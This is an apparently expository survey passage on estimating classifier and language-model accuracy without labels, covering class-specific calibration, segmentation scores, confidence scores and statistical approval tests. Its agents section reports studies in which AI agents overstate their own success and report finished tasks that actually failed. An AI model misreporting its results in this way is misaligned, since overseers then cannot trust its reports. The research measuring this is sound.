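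Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance under Domain Shifts with Class-Specific Confidence Scores*, explain why errors of this kind are common. A network trained mostly on moles often mistakes a melanoma for a mole but seldom the reverse, so its melanoma predictions are usually right, even when its confidence in them is low. The melanomas it misses are among its mole predictions, where its confidence is high.

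### A separate correction for each predicted class

Their solution is to fit a separate correction for each class. This has to be the predicted class, because the target images are unlabeled. MOVAL, Li and colleagues' 2026 software tool, does this for temperature scaling, difference of confidences and average thresholded confidence.

Let $\hat y_i$ be the predicted class of validation image $i$ and $q_i$ its confidence score. Of the $N_j$ validation images that the classifier assigns to class $j$, let $\alpha_j$ be the share it gets right. The threshold for class $j$ is

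$$t_j^* = \arg\min_t \left| \frac{1}{N_j} \sum_{i:\, \hat y_i = j} \mathbb{1}[q_i > t] \;-\; \alpha_j \right|$$

In the example, 95% of the mole predictions must be above the mole threshold and 96% of the melanoma predictions above the melanoma threshold. On the target data, the estimated accuracy is the share of images above the threshold for their predicted class.

The class-specific offset is the average confidence of the predictions for a class minus their accuracy. Subtracting it lowers the confidence of every mole prediction by four points and raises that of every melanoma prediction by 36. Using a separate temperature for each class has a similar effect. If every mole prediction had a confidence of exactly 99% and every melanoma prediction 60%, the temperatures would be 1.56 for moles and 0.13 for melanomas. After either correction, the expected confusion matrix has 96 melanomas found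 and 45 missed, and the estimated recall is correct.

These corrections stay fixed when the classifier moves to another clinic, so the estimated recall can be too high if the disease is more common there. Suppose the second clinic has twice as many melanomas per 1,000 patients, and the classifier still finds 68% of them. Its mole predictions now include 90 missed melanomas, so only 89% of the mole predictions are right. If the missed melanomas get the same confidence as real moles, the corrected estimate of accuracy on mole predictions is still 95%. The estimated recall then rises to 82%, 14 points above the true 68%.

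Li and colleagues tested an extreme case of this with photographs, using target data that contained only the two rarest of ten classes. Class-specific fitting reduced the error in estimated accuracy, averaged over all the methods, from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for the estimates to be usable.

### Combining several scores

MOVAL can apply these corrections to four confidence scores. Two are the maximum softmax probability and negative entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score called Doctor is based on the sum of the squared probabilities. The last, energy, uses the logits directly:

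$$q^{\text{energy}} = T \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j / T}$$

Adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged but raises the energy by 5, so energy contains information that the other three scores lack.

The MOVAL ensemble averages the corrected probabilities from three combinations of a confidence score and a correction method. To estimate classification accuracy, all three combinations use class-specific thresholds, but each uses a different score: maximum softmax probability, entropy or energy. Li and colleagues chose different combinations for other metrics and kinds of task. If they chose the combinations using the same test data on which they report the ensemble's errors, those errors are somewhat too low.

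MOVAL estimates recall, precision and F1 from expected counts, much like the method of Kivimäki and colleagues, but it fits a separate set of corrections for each metric. For F1, for example, it adjusts each class's correction until the class's estimated F1 matches its true F1 on the validation data.

### Results on photographs and skin lesions

Li and colleagues tested classification on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and skin lesions. They removed CIFAR training images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest, and made 95 corrupted test sets for each CIFAR dataset. They trained the skin classifier on 70% of HAM10000, which has 10,015 images in seven classes. Two thirds of the images are ordinary moles, 11% are melanomas, and the two rarest classes make up about 1% each. They used seven collections from other institutions as target data.

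The table gives mean absolute errors in points over all 197 shifts, averaged over the four scores. The errors in every row except the second are also averaged over every correction method that can estimate the metric.

| Estimated metric | Same correction for all classes | Separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all methods | 6.64 | 5.81 |
| Accuracy, threshold after temperature scaling | 4.45 | 2.93 |
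| AUROC | 9.19 | 6.04 |
| Recall | 20.40 | 14.96 |
| F1 | 21.25 | 13.95 |
| Precision | 31.23 | 26.99 |

Separate corrections improved the estimates of every metric, but only the accuracy estimates came close to being usable in a clinic. The precision estimates were nearly useless, and the recall estimates were typically off by 15 points, so a model with an estimated recall of 85% could easily have a true recall of 70%.

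Because 190 of the 197 shifts are corrupted photographs, the skin lesions barely affect these averages. On the seven skin collections alone, the ensemble's error was 3.9 points for accuracy, 14.7 for AUROC, 18.7 for precision, 23.0 for recall and 23.2 for F1. A clinic with a margin of five points might accept the accuracy estimate, but with some caution, because the standard deviation of its error was 3.8 points, which means that the estimate for at least one collection was off by about seven points or more. The recall estimate is too inaccurate for a clinic to rely on when approving a melanoma detector.

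In the independent chest X-ray tests, Flühmann and colleagues found a smaller recall error of 10.5 points with separate thresholds. Their classifiers had two classes instead of seven and many thousands of validation images, which may explain part of the difference.

Precision is especially hard to estimate. Li and colleagues point out that only the positive predictions can be used to calibrate the estimate, and there are few of these when the disease is rare. They advise clinics to treat a precision estimate as rough if the disease is very rare or its prevalence has changed, and to check it on a modest labeled sample.

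Recall is also fairly easy to measure directly, because it requires only images of patients who have the disease. If the clinic can find 100 biopsy-confirmed melanomas in its records, the standard error of the measured recall is at most five percentage points. To measure precision, a dermatologist could check 100 of the images that the model flags as melanoma.

Separate corrections can also make the accuracy estimate worse. Developers often train networks to give rare classes more weight. For one such network, the estimate was off by 5.8 points with separate thresholds after temperature scaling, compared with 4.4 for a single threshold. This kind of training changes which classes the network confuses when the data shifts, and an image assigned to the wrong class also gets the wrong correction. Sharing one correction among the eight classes that the network predicted most often, and another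 between the remaining two, reduced the ensemble's error from 5.5 to 3.7 points. A clinic should therefore ask the developer how the classifier was trained before choosing the corrections.

### How many labeled cases each class needs

Each additional correction has to be fitted on fewer images. Li and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by shrinking the validation set, which had equal numbers of each class. The table shows the ensemble's errors in points:

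| Validation images | Per class | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 300 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 600 | 60 | 2.9 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| 150 | 15 | 3.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 |
| 90 | 9 | 4.6 | 25.2 | 20.4 |

About 60 images per class are nearly as good as 300. The paper recommends using 5% of the validation data, which it equates with about 60 images per class, but 5% was 150 images, or 15 per class. With only nine images per class, sharing each correction between two classes lowers the recall error from 25.2 to 15.6 points.

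Sixty images per class are easy to collect when all classes are equally common, but if 1% of patients have the disease, a random sample needs about 6,000 labeled images to include 60 cases. The skin classifier's validation data had only about 35 dermatofibromas, a rare benign growth. If the classifier predicts a class 35 times and is right 80% of the time, the standard error of that accuracy is about seven percentage points, even without any shift.

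Separate corrections can be worse than none when there are too many classes. In *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) compared the two approaches on many datasets. Separate temperatures and thresholds gave better accuracy estimates on most of them, but raised the error from 6.0 to 8.9 points on cell images with 1,139 classes, many of which had only a few validation samples.

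A developer who knows how the new hospital's images will differ can also use the existing labeled images to estimate performance there. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) describes a method that alters chest X-rays to show what they might look like from another scanner or a patient of the other sex. The developer then measures performance on the altered images, whose labels are known. Across models and shifts, the changes in performance correlated at 0.93 with those on real shifted images, compared with 0.30 for the best older method. The effects of a change in patient population were harder to predict than those of a change of scanner. The method also can't account for differences that the developer doesn't think to simulate.

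### Outlining organs and lesions

Many medical programs perform segmentation. They outline an organ or a lesion by assigning a class to every pixel, or to every voxel (the equivalent of a pixel in a three-dimensional scan), rather than one class to the whole image. Segmentation is an extreme case of class imbalance, because nearly all of a brain scan is background.

The usual metric is the Dice score, which measures how well the program's outline overlaps with an expert's:

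$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

The Dice score uses the same formula as F1, applied to voxels instead of patients. As *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) explains, a program that marks everything as background has a Dice score of zero, however large the background is. The score is also more sensitive to small errors when the outlined structure is small.

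To estimate it, MOVAL uses the corrected probability $\hat p_{zij}$ that voxel $i$ of scan $z$ belongs to class $j$. For $Z$ scans, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{F1}}_j = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{z=1}^{Z} \frac{2 \sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat y_{zi} = j]\; \hat p_{zij}}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat y_{zi} = j] + \sum_i \hat p_{zij}}$$

The sum in the numerator is the expected number of correctly marked voxels. The denominator adds the number of marked voxels to the expected number of voxels that belong to the class.

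Suppose a network marks 100 voxels as a lesion, with an average probability of 90%, and the lesion probabilities of all the other voxels add up to 20. The expected number of correctly marked voxels is 90 and the expected size of the lesion is 110, so the estimated Dice score is 180/210, or 86%. Now suppose the scan contains a second lesion of 80 voxels, which the network missed because it gave them probabilities close to zero. The estimate is still 86%, but the true score is 180/290, or 62%.

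Li and colleagues tested this on MRI scans of the heart, the prostate and the brain. For each organ, they trained a network on scans from one site or scanner and tested it on scans from others, as well as on artificially altered scans. For the brain, they used 88 scans of stroke patients from one scanner for training and validation, and 565 from 12 other scanners for testing. The table gives mean absolute errors of the estimated Dice score in points. The thresholds use the maximum softmax probability.

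| Scans | Average confidence | One threshold | Separate thresholds | MOVAL ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, altered | 17.8 | 6.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Heart, other sites | 15.9 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Prostate, altered | 12.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Prostate, other sites | 18.9 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions, altered | 23.2 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Brain lesions, other scanners | 51.8 | 40.5 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

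Using a separate threshold for each class helps more in segmentation than in classification, because the background dominates the fit when all classes share one threshold. For the heart and prostate, the ensemble's errors are small enough for a hospital that allows a margin of five points, but the tests covered only four other heart sites and five other prostate datasets.

The estimate failed for brain lesions on other scanners, where it was off by 25.5 points. Li and colleagues report an average error of 7.7 points for all three-dimensional scans, but the other three errors in that average were only about two points each. The accuracy estimate on the same brain scans was off by only 0.1 points, since nearly every voxel is background. The ensemble's error was 7.9 points for precision but 29.3 for recall, so the problem was mainly with missed lesions, as in the example. Calibrating on more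 labeled scans from the original scanner made little difference, with an error of 26.3 points for one scan and 25.5 for all nine. A hospital that tested the estimator only on altered scans would have seen an error of 2.1 points and had no warning that it would fail on other scanners.

Some methods don't rely on the network's confidence. In the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues trained a second network to predict the Dice score from a scan and its outline. On prostate scans from other sites, the second network's error was 19.3 points, compared with 4.3 for separate thresholds. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) fits regressions that predict the fall in Dice score on heart ultrasound from measured differences between datasets. Like the regressions for classifiers, these require several labeled datasets.

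### Checking the distance from the training data

Confidence is least reliable on images unlike any the network has seen. A softmax output can show that an image lies between two known classes, but it may still be close to 100% for an image that resembles neither. Roschewitz and Glocker therefore add a distance check to average thresholded confidence, so that a prediction counts as correct only if its confidence is above the threshold and the image is close enough to the training data.

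To measure closeness, they take the network's feature vector $\phi(x)$ for the image and find the 25 training images with the nearest feature vectors, $\phi(x^{(1)}), \dots, \phi(x^{(25)})$. The average distance is

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{25} \sum_{k=1}^{25} \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x^{(k)}) \rVert$$

The cutoff is the distance that 99% of validation images don't exceed. Some classes are more spread out than others, so the full method sets a cutoff for each class and uses the cutoff for the image's predicted class. A class with fewer than 20 validation images gets the general cutoff. Without a shift, the check rejects about 1% of images, so it can lower the accuracy estimate by only about one percentage point.

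Unlike the regression on Fréchet distance, the check needs no labeled, shifted datasets. Roschewitz and Glocker tested it on 13 tasks, with 18 to 259 networks for each. The table gives mean absolute errors in points for some of the target data, with one temperature and one confidence threshold for all classes:

| Target data | Threshold alone | With distance check |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, two classes | 6.9 | 4.7 |
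| Tissue slides, nine classes | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Cell images | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 18.0 | 14.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 26.8 | 18.0 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sketches | 46.0 | 26.2 |
| Wildlife cameras | 7.2 | 9.1 |

The check reduced the error by a median of 30%. With it, the error was below five points on both sets of tissue slides, which came from other hospitals. The check also improved estimates based on agreement between two networks, by a median of 13%. It made the estimates worse for the wildlife cameras, where the cutoffs were poor because some species were missing from the validation data. The same could happen with a rare disease.

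The check can only lower an estimate, which helps when the estimate is too high, as it usually is. But unfamiliar images can also be easy to classify, and the check may then make the estimate too low. Roschewitz and Glocker accept that the estimates may become too pessimistic under a very large shift, and argue that a false alarm is better than an overestimate. For a hospital, a false alarm means labeling some images unnecessarily.

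To run the check, the hospital needs the network's feature vectors, which many commercial products don't provide, and a set of vectors from the developer's training images. The check also won't find every missed case. A melanoma passes if its feature vector is close to those of the moles in the training data.

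## Language models answering questions without an answer key

Suppose the second hospital also wants a language model to answer its staff's questions about drugs and procedures. It has 10,000 past questions but no list of correct answers. An X-ray classifier gives a probability to each of a few classes. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a new softmax output for each token.

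Multiplying an answer's token probabilities gives the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is right. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with a probability of 50%, "It's Paris" with 30%, "The capital is Paris" with 15% and "Lyon" with 5%. The model is right 95% of the time, but its most probable wording has a probability of only 50%. The product also shrinks as answers get longer. Twenty tokens at 95% each multiply to 36%, whether or not the answer is correct.

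Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because the answer is a single letter. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) therefore used average confidence as a baseline for multiple-choice questions but not for questions that a model answers from memory in its own words.

### Four substitute scores

For free text, researchers mostly use one of these scores:

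- **Answer-token probability** is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T}$ for $T$ tokens. It can cover the whole response or only the final answer. Twenty tokens at 95% now score 95%, so length no longer matters, but the score isn't the probability of any event.
- **Stated confidence** is a probability that the model writes down when a prompt asks how likely its answer is to be correct.
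- **P(True)** comes from a second prompt, which shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. The score is the probability of the token "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".
- **Self-consistency** is the share of further responses, sampled from the same model, that agree with the answer.

Self-consistency requires a rule for deciding when two answers agree. Numbers can be compared exactly. For text, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) used a small language model to check whether each answer implies the other. Researchers also count agreement in different ways. If seven of ten responses agree and the other three all differ, the majority's share is 70%, but only 21 of the 45 possible pairs (47%) match.

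The simplest dataset estimate is again the mean of the scores. Here are made-up scores for four questions, with ten extra samples for each:

| Question | Answer tokens | Stated confidence | P(True) | Self-consistency | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 90% | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | 85% | 90% | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| 3 | 70% | 85% | 50% | 40% | No |
| 4 | 95% | 90% | 80% | 100% | No |
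| Mean | 85% | 90% | 75% | 80% | 50% |

The self-consistency estimate is 30 points too high, and the fourth question alone accounts for 25 of them. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) give a real example in *Operadic consistency* of a mistake that could produce such a row. They asked a model who the female star of *Gone with the Wind* was married to, and it answered Clark Gable, her co-star. If a model associates the two names strongly enough, it will give the same wrong answer every time. Taking a thousand samples instead of ten would then not help, because the extra samples only measure more precisely how often the model repeats itself. Separately trained networks can make different mistakes, but these samples all come from one network.

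### One response or many

A language model can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish confidence in one response from the model's expected accuracy on the question. Let $C$ be 1 if a sampled response is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $\mu$ be the probability that it is correct. For a confidence $s$ that depends only on the question,

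$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s - C)^2\big] = (s - \mu)^2 + \mu(1 - \mu)$$

If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a confidence of 70% is exactly right as an estimate of $\mu$. Its expected squared error against a single response, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, is still 0.21, all of it due to chance.

The distinction matters for deciding how many attempts to give a model on one question. It matters much less for accuracy on a dataset, because the mean of $\mu$ is also the expected accuracy with one response per question. With 1,000 independently answered questions, the measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of at most 1.6 percentage points.

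Yang and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question from three fairly small models, using seven datasets of facts, mathematics and exam questions. They report the Brier score, here the mean of $(s - \mu)^2$, but not the error in estimating accuracy on a whole dataset. The Brier score still puts an upper limit on that error, because the square of the average gap can't exceed the average squared gap. For the model gpt-oss-20b on a set of mathematics problems, stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.019, so mean confidence was within 14 points of the accuracy, and possibly much closer.

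The limits are more informative when the score is very poor. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B was right 3% of the time. Its P(True), which in this study came from asking whether it could answer the question, had a Brier score of 0.60. No gap can exceed 1, so squaring a gap never makes it larger, and the gaps must have averaged at least 60 points in size. Almost all of that must be overestimation, because P(True) can be too low only on the 3% of questions the model got right. Mean P(True) was therefore at least 54 points above the model's accuracy.

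Labels helped a great deal. Recalibrating on labeled questions reduced the Brier score from 0.60 to 0.03. For two of the three models, the best method was generally a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts $\mu$ from the network's internal activations. Training the probe also requires labeled questions.

### Calibrating on agreement instead of labels

Zollo and colleagues recalibrate confidence without labels and with only two responses per question. Their method has three steps:

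1. For each unlabeled question, sample two responses. Record a score for the first one, such as its token probability, and whether the second agrees with it.
2. Fit a step function that never decreases and turns the score into a rate of agreement. If 70 out of 100 responses with scores near 90% have a second response that agrees, a score of 90% becomes a confidence of about 70%.
3. For a new question, sample one response and apply the function to its score.

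A single yes or no gives little information about one question, but the average over many questions with similar scores is accurate. The resulting confidence provably becomes calibrated to self-consistency as the number of questions grows. Calibration to correctness also requires self-consistency to match accuracy among answers with the same confidence, which won't happen if a model is consistently wrong.

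They tested nine reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on up to five datasets each. This gave 36 pairs of model and dataset, with 1,000 questions per dataset. A more elaborate version also learned the score itself from the model's activations. The table gives the expected calibration error in points:

| Confidence score | Mathematics | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
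| Token probability, whole response | 10.2 | 29.3 |
| Token probability, final answer only | 14.7 | 44.5 |
| Stated confidence | 13.5 | 40.1 |
| Token probability, recalibrated on agreement | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| Self-consistency with 100 samples | 3.7 | 14.4 |
| Learned score, trained and recalibrated on true labels | 3.8 | 6.4 |

The probability of the final answer was the worst score, probably because the answer is already determined by the time the model finishes its reasoning. On factual questions, the error was still 14.4 points with 100 samples, so the problem there is mostly that the model repeats the same mistakes.

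These are errors in per-answer calibration, and the study doesn't report how far the estimated accuracy on a dataset was from the true accuracy. As with image classifiers, that gap can be no larger than the calibration error, but it may be smaller. For the recalibrated score on factual questions, the calibration error averaged 9.4 points, so it can't justify approving a model with a margin of five points.

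Someone who only wants the dataset estimate can skip the step function, because fitting it doesn't change the mean. The average of the new confidences over the same questions equals the share of questions on which the two responses agreed. Jiang and colleagues studied this agreement rate for pairs of image classifiers, and it equals accuracy only under a similar calibration assumption.

The step function also transfers poorly. When Zollo and colleagues fitted it on one set of factual questions and tested it on another, the calibration error was 18.0 points. Transferring it between two mathematics datasets gave an error of 14.0 points, worse than the 10.1 for raw token probability. The hospital should therefore fit it on its own questions, which it can do without labels.

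### Medical, legal and financial reasoning

In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) used harder and more varied material. Their benchmark has 347,496 responses from six reasoning models, with a correctness label for each response. They trained more than ten kinds of confidence estimator on labeled answers from ten datasets and tested them on six others, which covered medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning.

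The estimator that ranked answers best read the text of the response. It scored a correct answer above a wrong one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A different estimator had the lowest calibration error, at 14.8 points. More complicated designs didn't reliably beat simpler ones. These too are per-answer results. The ranking figure doesn't measure how accurate the dataset estimate is, because adding 20 points to every confidence would shift the estimate by 20 points without changing the ranking. The calibration error does limit how far off the dataset estimate can be, but a limit of 14.8 points is too high to be useful.

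The benchmark also leaves out about 6.5% of the responses, mainly because they were empty or stuck in a loop. This makes sense for comparing estimators, but a hospital would have to count those responses as failures. On the test questions, about 15% of responses are missing for the smallest model and 2% for the largest. If a model is right on 80% of its usable responses but 15% of all its responses are unusable, its accuracy counting all responses is 68%.

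### Studies that measured the error in dataset accuracy

*Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* trained a second model to predict a language model's accuracy on a whole dataset from a summary of its confidences. The second model's training examples were other datasets on which the language model's accuracy was known. Among the combinations of model and task tested, the mean absolute error was lowest for OPT-13B, an early model, on multiple-choice questions. It was 3.9 points with 200 unlabeled questions and 2.6 with 1,000.

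Bottman and colleagues estimated accuracy on free-text questions that require two steps. They asked the model the whole question, then asked for each step separately, inserting the first answer into the second question. For the film question, the model was asked who the female star was and then who that person was married to. It answered Vivien Leigh and then named both of her husbands, which contradicted its direct answer of Clark Gable. The score is how often the two methods give the same answer, and it can reveal mistakes that the model would repeat every time it was asked the whole question.

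They tested 12 models on four datasets of 403 to 625 questions. For each dataset, they fitted a line from the agreement rate to the true accuracy on 11 models and used it to estimate the accuracy of the twelfth. The table shows absolute errors in points:

| Dataset | Two routes, average | Two routes, worst model | Self-consistency, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.8 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| MuSiQue | 2.3 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
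| StrategyQA | 2.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| DROP | 4.7 | 13.1 | 4.9 |

The overall averages were 3.0 points for the two routes and 4.6 for self-consistency, which also needed ten responses per question instead of three. P(True) did not correlate significantly with accuracy across models on any of the four datasets.

An average error of 3.0 points would be small enough for many decisions, but the hospital couldn't use this method because the accuracies of the other 11 models came from an answer key for the same questions. Anyone with that key could grade the twelfth model directly. A more useful test would fit the line on one dataset and apply it to another. Accuracies on HotpotQA also ranged only from about 15% to 38%, so guessing the midpoint for every model would have been off by no more than 12 points. People also wrote the two-step versions of the questions, and the hospital would have to write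 two-step versions of its own questions.

*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy when both the model and the dataset are new. Its example is a company that wants a model to turn employees' questions into database queries and would need weeks of experts' time to write the correct queries. The paper's method, MetaEvaluator, extends the regressions that Guillory and colleagues fitted for one classifier at a time. It uses reference models whose accuracy on many datasets is known, and describes each dataset by how much a model's behavior changes between its training data and that dataset. A function shared by all the models predicts accuracy from this description and a short list of numbers specific to each model. Only that list has to be adjusted for a new model.

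They judge the evaluator by its mean absolute error on dataset accuracy, which is the right measure for approval, and report that its estimates track true performance closely for both database queries and images. The evaluator needs to know how the new model behaves on its own training data, which companies that sell language models rarely share. It also learns from partly artificial datasets, including generated queries and edited photographs, so it could fail when the real shift is of another kind, as the regressions fitted on blurred images did.

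*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) also estimates a model's accuracy on each dataset, by predicting which answers are wrong and counting them. But it evaluates the estimates by rank correlation, which doesn't measure how far they are from the true accuracy.

### Grading a few answers

The hospital could instead have a doctor grade 100 randomly chosen answers, which would estimate the model's accuracy with a standard error of at most five percentage points. That is no worse than most of the results above, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about the model's confidence. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, argue that anyone who deploys a language model has to grade some answers first anyway. They use the grades to train a classifier that predicts whether a new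 answer is correct, partly from how the model did on similar questions. The classifier consistently beat the scores it was built from, but they too evaluate confidence answer by answer.

A graded random sample can also correct an estimate made from all the questions. Suppose average confidence is 82% on the full 10,000 questions. On a sample of 100 graded answers, average confidence is 80% and accuracy is 68%, an overconfidence of 12 points. Subtracting 12 points from 82% gives an estimated accuracy of 70%. This is the difference of confidences method with labels from the target data. Because the sample is random, its overconfidence differs from the full set's only by chance, so the correction no longer relies on an assumption about the shift.

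How many labels this saves depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The random error of the corrected estimate depends on the variance of $s - C$, and the error of plain grading depends on the variance of $C$. The accuracies that Zollo and colleagues report give an average variance of $C$ of about 0.170 over their 36 pairs. The mean squared gap between confidence and correctness, which is an upper limit on the variance of $s - C$, was 0.167 for the recalibrated token probability and 0.125 for self-consistency with 100 samples. The recalibrated token probability would therefore save about two labels in 100, and self-consistency about 26. Self-consistency would also require a million extra responses, which few hospitals would generate to avoid grading 26 answers.

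Combining several models can further reduce the labeling needed. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) starts with the scores that several classifiers give to the same examples. Its method alternates between estimating how the scores are distributed within each true class and using those distributions to compute how likely each unlabeled example is to belong to each class. Labeled examples keep their known class throughout. Once the estimates stabilize, the method randomly draws labels for the unlabeled examples from these probabilities, evaluates the classifiers against them, and averages the results over many draws.

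With 20, 50 or 100 labeled examples and 1,000 unlabeled ones, the method reduced the error in the accuracy estimate by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labels alone. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, an estimate from 20 labels would typically be off by about 7 points, so the same reduction would bring the error down to about 1.4 points. In one of the five datasets, language models sorted news articles by topic. The method requires a fixed set of classes and a probability for each, so it is better suited to models that sort messages or flag records than to models that write answers. It also assumes that the labeled and unlabeled examples come from the same distribution, so labels from the first hospital could not be used to estimate accuracy elsewhere.

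### Agents and long answers

The tests that measured the error in estimates of dataset accuracy used multiple-choice questions, short factual answers and database queries. Reports, summaries and treatment plans lack a tested estimator, partly because two long texts can agree on some points and differ on others. The work of agents, which carry out a task through many steps such as running programs and editing files, also lacks one. Two correct repairs to a program may have no line in common, and an agent can't repeat a payment to see whether the results agree.

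The obvious substitute is to ask the agent how likely it is to have succeeded. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this with 100 difficult programming tasks and three models that were current at the start of 2026. A second copy of each model reviewed the finished work and gave a probability of success:

| Model | Average stated probability | True success rate |
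|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were 34 to 55 points too high. Newer models complete more tasks of this kind, which would narrow the gap even if their stated confidence didn't improve. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered overconfidence by up to 15 points. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the probabilities about equally for successes and failures, so a recalibration fitted to labeled tasks did better.

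Asking partway through the work didn't solve the problem either. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% after a quarter of the steps to 17% after three quarters. It must have passed the true rate of 27% somewhere in between, but finding that point would have required knowing the true rate. Agreement between the models was also a poor sign of accuracy. Before starting, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) likewise found that models overestimate their probability of success before and during long tasks, although they do better than chance at telling which tasks they can complete.

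Counting the tasks that an agent reports as finished is no better. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that operate everyday apps, where the database shows whether a task was done. Agents that explicitly signal completion reported success in 76% of their failures. Language models acting as judges made similar mistakes because they treated confident wording or a long series of actions as evidence of success. A classifier that used the agent's sequence of actions ranked true and false successes correctly 95% of the time on tasks it hadn't seen. Such a classifier might make it possible to estimate the success rate, but training it requires tasks with known outcomes.

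## A statistical test for accepting a model on new data

Suppose the second hospital will accept a drop in the X-ray classifier's accuracy of at most five points, and the estimated drop is four. The hospital still can't be sure the classifier is acceptable, because another batch of X-rays from the same patients might have given an estimate of six. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical test that turns the estimate into a verdict of "suitable" or "inconclusive". The test is meant to limit how often a hospital approves a model whose accuracy has fallen too far.

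### From twelve signals to one probability

The filter requires two sets of labeled source data that the developers held out of training. One is for fitting the filter and the other, the test set, is for comparison. The hospital supplies unlabeled target data, which Pouget and colleagues call user data. There are four steps:

1. Compute 12 signals from the classifier's output on each image.
2. On the fitting set, record whether each prediction was correct, and fit a logistic regression that turns the signals into a probability of being correct.
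3. Apply the regression to the test set and to the user data, and average the probabilities on each.
4. Test whether the user average is at most a margin $m$ below the test average. If the test shows this, the verdict is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

Five of the signals come from the softmax output: the largest probability, the standard deviation of the probabilities, their entropy, the ratio of the two largest, and the sum of the top 10%. Four come directly from the logits: their mean, their maximum, their standard deviation, and the gap between the two largest. The last three are the energy, the loss the classifier would have if its prediction were correct, and the difference between this loss and the loss for the runner-up class.

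The regression gives each signal $s_k$ a weight and passes the total through the logistic function:

$$c(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 s_1(x) + \dots + w_{12} s_{12}(x))}}$$

Some of the signals are the same number in different forms. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the gap between the top two is 1, the ratio of their probabilities is $e^1$, or 2.72, and the difference in loss is −1. These copies can still help because they let the regression fit a curve instead of only a straight line. But all 12 signals come from the same logits, so if the network uses only a shortcut, none of them can be used to detect what it left out.

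On the fitting set, the average of $c(x)$ equals the share of correct predictions, as it always does in ordinary logistic regression with a constant term. The average on the test set should also be close to the true accuracy there, since both sets come from the source distribution. It is not guaranteed to be close on the user data.

### Why the null hypothesis is that the model is worse

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that you reject only if the data contradict it strongly enough. The significance level, usually 5%, is the highest acceptable probability of rejecting the claim when it is true. In most clinical trials, the null hypothesis is that two treatments work equally well, as *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains. The hospital's null hypothesis would be that accuracy hasn't changed, and the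 hospital would approve the model unless it found a significant drop.

This would be a bad rule for approval, because a small sample rarely shows a significant drop, even when the model is bad. *Null regions* gives the example of a new cancer treatment with fewer side effects than the old one. If a trial finds no significant difference between them, the new treatment may still be much worse, because the trial may have been too small to detect the difference. Conversely, a very large trial can find a significant difference that is too small to matter. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because an ordinary test had found no significant difference.

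A hospital would make this mistake if it treated a silent alarm as an approval. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built an alarm called D3M. It draws many slightly different versions of a classifier's last layer, finds the version that disagrees most with the classifier on a batch of unlabeled data, and raises an alarm if this disagreement is unusually high compared with batches of source data. They compared it with seven other methods on data where accuracy was known to have fallen. The table shows how often there was no alarm:

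| Target data | D3M, 10 samples | D3M, 50 samples | Best method, 50 samples | Worst method, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 62% | 31% | 2% | 73% |
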